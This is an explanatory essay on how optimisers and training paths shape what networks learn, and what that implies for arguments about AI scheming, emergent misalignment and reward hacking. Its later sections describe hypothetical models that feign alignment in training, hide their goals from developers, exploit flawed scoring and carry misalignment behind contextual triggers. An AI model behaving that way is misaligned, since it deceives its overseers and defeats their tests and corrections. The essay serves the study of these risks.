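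The choice of optimiser affects the path of training more directly. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers have judged optimisers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they reach. SGD adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, so it tends to overshoot when several weights could fix the same error. Shampoo, another optimiser, estimates how changing one weight affects the gradients for others. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that this avoids wasted movement and so produces more compact representations.

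In an example from Pascanu and colleagues, a small network learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task one after another. From the same starting weights, the optimizer Shampoo produced representations that varied along fewer directions than those from SGD or AdamW, and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. The researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to systematic tests. They stopped each run based on its test performance, so the runs may have ended at different training losses.

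Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) made a sharper comparison in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon is a fast optimiser that developers have adopted for some large language models. It splits each weight matrix's update into modes and gives them equal strength. In a deep linear network, a simplified Muon therefore advances all the modes at the same speed instead of one after another.

The researchers tested the consequences on a network with seven input sources and seven output sources joined by a shared hidden layer. Each input source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to produce the right vector for each number. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of sources. Both SGD and the simplified Muon reduced the training loss to essentially zero. The network trained with SGD had found the structure the pairings shared, so it also gave correct answers for pairings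 it had never seen. The network trained with the simplified Muon had instead memorised its training pairings.

The data, network and loss were the same, so a theory that ranks solutions only by their loss and the loss landscape around them would predict the same solution for both optimisers. Each optimiser's preference could still be described as a property of the endpoint, such as low rank for SGD, but each would need a different property. This is strong evidence that the path affects the endpoint, though only in a very small linear network.

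Learning modes one at a time isn't always better. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position also indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape, and their best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher than with Muon. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, networks trained with SGD favoured it, and Muon did better.

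Batch noise can partly restore the sequence. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that the simplified Muon uses the sign of the slope for each mode and ignores its size. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to a slope of 0.1, the sign is positive about 54% of the time, so it averages 0.08. For a slope of 0.2, it averages 0.16. Averaged over many noisy steps, movement is again roughly proportional to the slope. As before, let u be the learned strength of a mode and s its target. Without noise, u grows at rate √u until it reaches s. When the noise is strong, u grows at a rate proportional to √u·(s − u).

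For the earlier example, with three modes that all start at 0.0001, these equations give the following times for each mode to reach half its target. Each column has its own unit of time, so only the order and spacing within a column are meaningful.

| Strength of mode | Gradient descent | Simplified Muon, no noise | Simplified Muon, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
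| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Without noise, the weakest mode finishes first because it has the least distance to cover. With noise, the modes finish in the same order as under gradient descent, but with less separation between them. In Jacobs and Burkholz's theory, more layers increase this separation. In their experiments on image and language models, smaller batches also led to representations with lower effective rank. But Dragutinović and colleagues used random batches in the seven-source experiment, and the simplified Muon still memorised the pairings. Batch noise can therefore push Muon towards learning in sequence, but it isn't always strong enough to change the solution Muon reaches.

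## What follows for arguments about the goals a trained model acquires?

Suppose every training image shows either a blue shape of one kind or a red shape of another. A classifier could sort them by colour or by shape with the same training loss. You could tell which rule it had learned only by testing it on new images with the colours swapped. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses this example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk transcript, and reports that networks consistently pick colour.

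He is concerned about the same ambiguity in goals. A model may behave well in training because it aims at what its developers want, or because behaving well now will help it to achieve something else later. Hubinger calls the second case deceptive alignment, and other writers call it scheming. Both models would get the same training score, so arguments about how likely scheming is rest on premises about how training selects among solutions that fit equally well. (A model's goal here means a consistent aim that would predict its behaviour in new situations. Whether future models will have goals in this sense is an open question.)

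### High and low path dependence

Hubinger distinguishes high path dependence, where similar training runs can end in very different models, from low path dependence, where they end in essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on. If path dependence is high, one has to ask how training would reach each of those models. His evidence for high path dependence includes copies of BERT that generalised differently after further training on the same data. For low path dependence, he cites grokking and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

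This division differs slightly from the one between kinetic and static accounts, since every run might take the same path. Hubinger allows for such a case but sets it aside.

In both analyses, he assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Under high path dependence, he then asks how many changes each kind of model requires and how much each change improves performance. Training starts from a model with rough proxies for the intended goal. For example, an agent trained on a game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen learned to go right, not to get the coin.

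| Kind of model | What training has to build | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned: the developers' goal is its own | Near-perfect proxies, before the model understands that it is in training | Each correction to a proxy helps less than the last, while learning about the world still pays |
| Corrigibly aligned: it aims at whatever the developers want | A link from its goal to its knowledge of what they want | It could link to many slightly wrong things, and each mistake costs performance |
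| Deceptively aligned: it plays along to pursue its own goal later | Long-term versions of the proxies it already has | Few further changes, if it can already plan |

Hubinger thinks the last path is the shortest. A model that wants coins for ever and understands its training would conclude that it should behave well for now. Its behaviour would immediately become as good as its understanding of the task allows. From then on, its original goals would no longer affect its score, so training would stop correcting them.

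These goals might not stay fixed, though. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that if many goals lead to the same behaviour in training, other pressures such as regularisation could move a model from one goal to another. A scheme to protect the model's goals might then fail.

Hubinger's argument depends on the path to a long-term goal being short, but it also requires that a slightly longer-term goal already improve performance, because gradient descent won't take the path otherwise. When a listener asked whether training could replace proxies gradually in the corrigible case, he answered that a new circuit could form alongside the old ones and slowly replace them. Something similar happened in grokking, where the trigonometric circuit grew next to the lookup table. But he describes the extension to long-term goals as one simple modification, without breaking it into smaller steps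 that each improve performance.

### Would each small step towards scheming pay?

Carlsmith examines this gap in his "nearest max-reward goal" argument. By the time a model understands its situation, it will probably still have a goal that doesn't earn the maximum reward, and it will know enough to earn more by deliberately aiming for a high score. If the easiest way for SGD to raise the reward is to give the model a goal that makes it scheme, SGD will do so. "Easiest" roughly means the direction in which reward rises most steeply.

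Carlsmith doubts that small changes towards scheming would always raise the reward. If a model's curiosity extends slightly further into the future, it may still have no reason to scheme, for example because it couldn't escape modification within that time. A model whose goal extends beyond the period that training rewards can also waste effort on results that earn nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects could block the path. Suppose that a model cares about results up to T days beyond the rewarded period, and that each of those days lowers its reward by 0.001. Suppose also that it has a reason to play along only when T exceeds 30, and that playing along raises its reward by 0.1. A model with T = 31 then gets about 0.07 more reward than one with T = 0, but each added day up to 30 lowers the reward, so SGD would shorten the horizon rather than lengthen it. If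 the gain instead grew from the first day, by more than 0.001 per day, each added day would raise the reward and SGD could reach T = 31.

The model might need new ways of thinking as well as a new goal. Hubinger's short path assumes that a model's planning ability is separate from its goals, so that changing a goal immediately redirects everything else. Carlsmith suspects that real models may be messier, with goals, habits and skills mixed together. If a long-term goal and the reasoning that leads from it to good behaviour both had to form from nothing, the benefit would depend on their product. Neither would have a slope at first, as in the two-weight network at a = b = 0.

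Carlsmith considers the need for small steps a relatively strong objection to this route to scheming, but he doesn't think it rules the route out. Intuitions about what small improvements can't produce are unreliable (people once doubted that they could produce eyes), and a network can change in a vast number of directions. Theorems about staircases and parities can't settle the question, because they apply to targets with known inputs and a known loss, and nobody has described scheming in those terms.

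If such steps exist, it still matters whether a scheming goal is the nearest to the model's current goal. Carlsmith's main reason to think so is that very many goals could motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to whatever goal the model has. If a hundred scheming goals and ten others would all earn full reward, and their distances from the current goal are random and independent, the nearest is a scheming one with probability 100/110, or 91%. But the distances may not be independent, because each scheming goal may require the same extension of the time horizon. If that shared change made up the whole distance, the hundred goals would share a single distance and count as one, so the nearest would be a non-scheming goal with probability 10/11, also 91%.

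Earlier training also gives the non-scheming goals a head start, because it has already moved the model towards behaviour that earns reward. A model that collects round gold objects needs only a small correction to collect gold coins. Its habits and patterns of attention would need little change, whereas a schemer might have to change many of them.

A model could also become a schemer without training rewarding each step towards scheming. It might pick up a long-term goal early in training because the goal happened to correlate with good performance. Once it understood its situation, it could plan to perform well in training as a means to that goal, and training would then reinforce this behaviour. This path requires only that training not remove the goal before the model understands that it is in training. In reinforcement learning, the model must also sometimes produce the scheming behaviour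 by itself.

Developers can try to close this path by offering a model the chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and training it not to accept. Carlsmith warns that this works less well once the model understands its situation, because a schemer might refuse the offer to look harmless. Hubinger likewise recommends inspecting and correcting a model's proxies early, before it has any reason to hide them. He expects that retraining a model caught deceiving would mostly make it more cautious, because that is a smaller change than replacing its goals. These recommendations depend on early corrections lasting, but later training could undo them if path dependence is low.

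### Counting goals

A counting argument leaves out the path that training takes. In the general form that *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out, if we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In Carlsmith's version, a non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more ways to be a high-scoring schemer than a high-scoring non-schemer, so SGD will probably find a schemer.

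Hubinger's analysis of low path dependence includes a similar argument about simplicity. He treats a model as a picture of the world, a planning procedure and a goal, and assumes that all the candidate models share the first two. An aligned model has to specify what its developers want, which may be complicated, but a schemer can have any simple long-term goal. The schemer needs extra computation to work out each time that playing along serves its goal. Hubinger expects this disadvantage to matter less than the advantage in simplicity, because he thinks selecting for minimal computation produces models that generalise badly.

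He concludes that training favours deception by default under both high and low path dependence, but he doesn't know how strongly. If the bias is 10 bits (a factor of about a thousand), a modest change to training might reverse it. If it is 10,000 bits, developers might need to redesign training completely.

The strict form of the counting argument needs SGD to be about equally likely to reach each high-scoring model. Either the paths to all of them would have to be equally easy, or training would have to move between solutions so freely that the path stopped mattering. Carlsmith doubts this premise. He points out that even if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, a hundred extra training steps could overcome the imbalance if each step halved the number of candidates. He relies more on a "hazy" version, in which a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility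 deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat more capable than humans.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). By the same reasoning, they argue, networks should always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than generalise. They give the case of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples and did generalise. The number of functions that fit those examples has about 430 million digits, and the share of them that get even half of the remaining sums right is too small to compute with standard tools.

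They argue that the error is to assign equal probability to every possibility without knowing how the process selects among them. The answer also depends on how the possibilities are divided. For example, a die lands on each face equally often, but it doesn't come to rest equally often at every angle. They make the same objection to the hazy version, since there also seem to be "lots of ways" for a network to overfit.

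The parody shows that SGD doesn't choose uniformly among functions. One can instead count settings of the weights, which under the volume hypothesis gives the right answer for addition. A counting argument for scheming could also count weight settings, but it would need an estimate of how much of weight space scheming models fill, and neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger provides one. If the kinetic account is right, even a correct estimate might not predict where SGD ends up.

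A difference between scheming and overfitting also weakens the parody. Extra training data rules out functions that overfit, because they make mistakes on new examples of the same kind. A successful schemer makes no such mistakes until it sees an opportunity that training never offered, so more of these examples wouldn't rule it out. Deep learning's success on ordinary test data is therefore only weak evidence about which of two models training will produce when both behave the same on all such data.

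Belrose and Pope also object, independently of the parody, that counting goals makes sense only if a model has something like a slot that could hold any of them. They think training is more likely to produce many habits triggered by different situations, which we then describe as a goal. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Like the counting argument, this argument is about the endpoint of training. It assumes that SGD's general bias towards smooth functions extends to the behaviour of capable language models, which remains a conjecture.

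### When narrow training has broad effects

Researchers can test some ideas about what generalises on existing language models, without waiting for one that schemes. Betley and colleagues found that after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained further on deliberately insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also found the effect in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed beforehand had not expected emergent misalignment, so it is doubtful that anyone could have predicted it from a general theory of how training selects goals.

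If a model's training examples all contain risky financial advice, it could fit them in at least two ways, by learning to give bad advice only about money or about everything. The narrow solution needs the same change in behaviour as the broad one, plus a condition that restricts it to finance. But every training question is about finance, so a model that had learned the broad solution wouldn't lower its loss by adding the condition. A model might still learn the narrow solution directly if the features that training changes respond only to financial questions.

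*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. If efficiency means what it does in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, and stability means that small changes to the weights do little harm, both are properties of the finished solution. They could explain why training tends to produce the general solution, but so could a steeper path to it, and measuring finished solutions can't separate these explanations.

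Zhang and colleagues varied the training path more directly. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules raised the rate again partway through training, which might move the weights into a different valley of the loss. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment on unrelated questions. A large difference in alignment would suggest that this run had found a narrower solution. The largest difference was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more data. Chance would produce that pattern, because the largest of many noisy differences is above zero even when all the runs are equally aligned.

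On this evidence, the schedule had little effect on the endpoint. This counts against the kinetic account, since the experiment tested whether the training route matters. But the changes were far milder than Liu and colleagues' bad starting point, which they produced by training on random labels. Here, all the runs started from the same model and learned from the same data. Zhang and colleagues also can't tell whether their runs reached one minimum or several that all lead to broad misalignment.

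Before the harmful training, Zhang and colleagues measured the starting model's internal response to each test question. These measurements predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how safely the trained model answered. The training also shifted the model's internal responses to training questions and test questions in similar directions. At the last word or word fragment of each question, the shifts were more alike where the starting model already represented the questions similarly. This suggests that misalignment spreads along similarities that exist before training. The measurements don't distinguish between a static account, which could include these similarities in its prior, and a kinetic account, in which they would determine which changes come easily.

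*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tests whether misalignment lasts once a model has acquired it. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase it almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this effect to the length of the responses in their data. When they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly. In these experiments, then, a model's earlier training didn't permanently fix it in either state. However, each reversal came from new training data, so the result doesn't show which solution a model would reach if the same data arrived in a different order. Other studies could repeat the researchers' early mistake, because what looks like a persistent goal, or an easily removed one, may depend on a superficial feature of the examples.

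### Reward hacking and changed instructions

A model can also learn bad behaviour from training that nobody designed to be harmful. In reward hacking, it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using training similar to that of its commercial models. The model that learned to hack also became misaligned in other situations, and changing the instructions it received during training changed what generalised.

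This can be read as evidence for the kinetic account, since the same kind of hack had different consequences depending on how the model learned it. A model that already follows instructions needs to change very little to start hacking when the instructions permit it, but when they don't, it may have to become more willing to ignore what people want, and that change could affect its behavior in other situations.

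But the instructions are part of the model's input, so changing them also changes which final policies fit the training data. If the instructions permit exploiting the scoring, "follow the instructions" and "exploit the scoring" both earn the reward, but without that permission only the second does. An account that ignores the path training takes could predict different generalisation from this difference alone. An experiment to isolate the effect of the path would have to give every model the same examples, some with permission and some without, and vary only their order.

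Such changes may also have less effect than they appear to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that a model seems well behaved until something in its input resembles the training situation. Such a model would pass alignment tests that don't include this kind of input.
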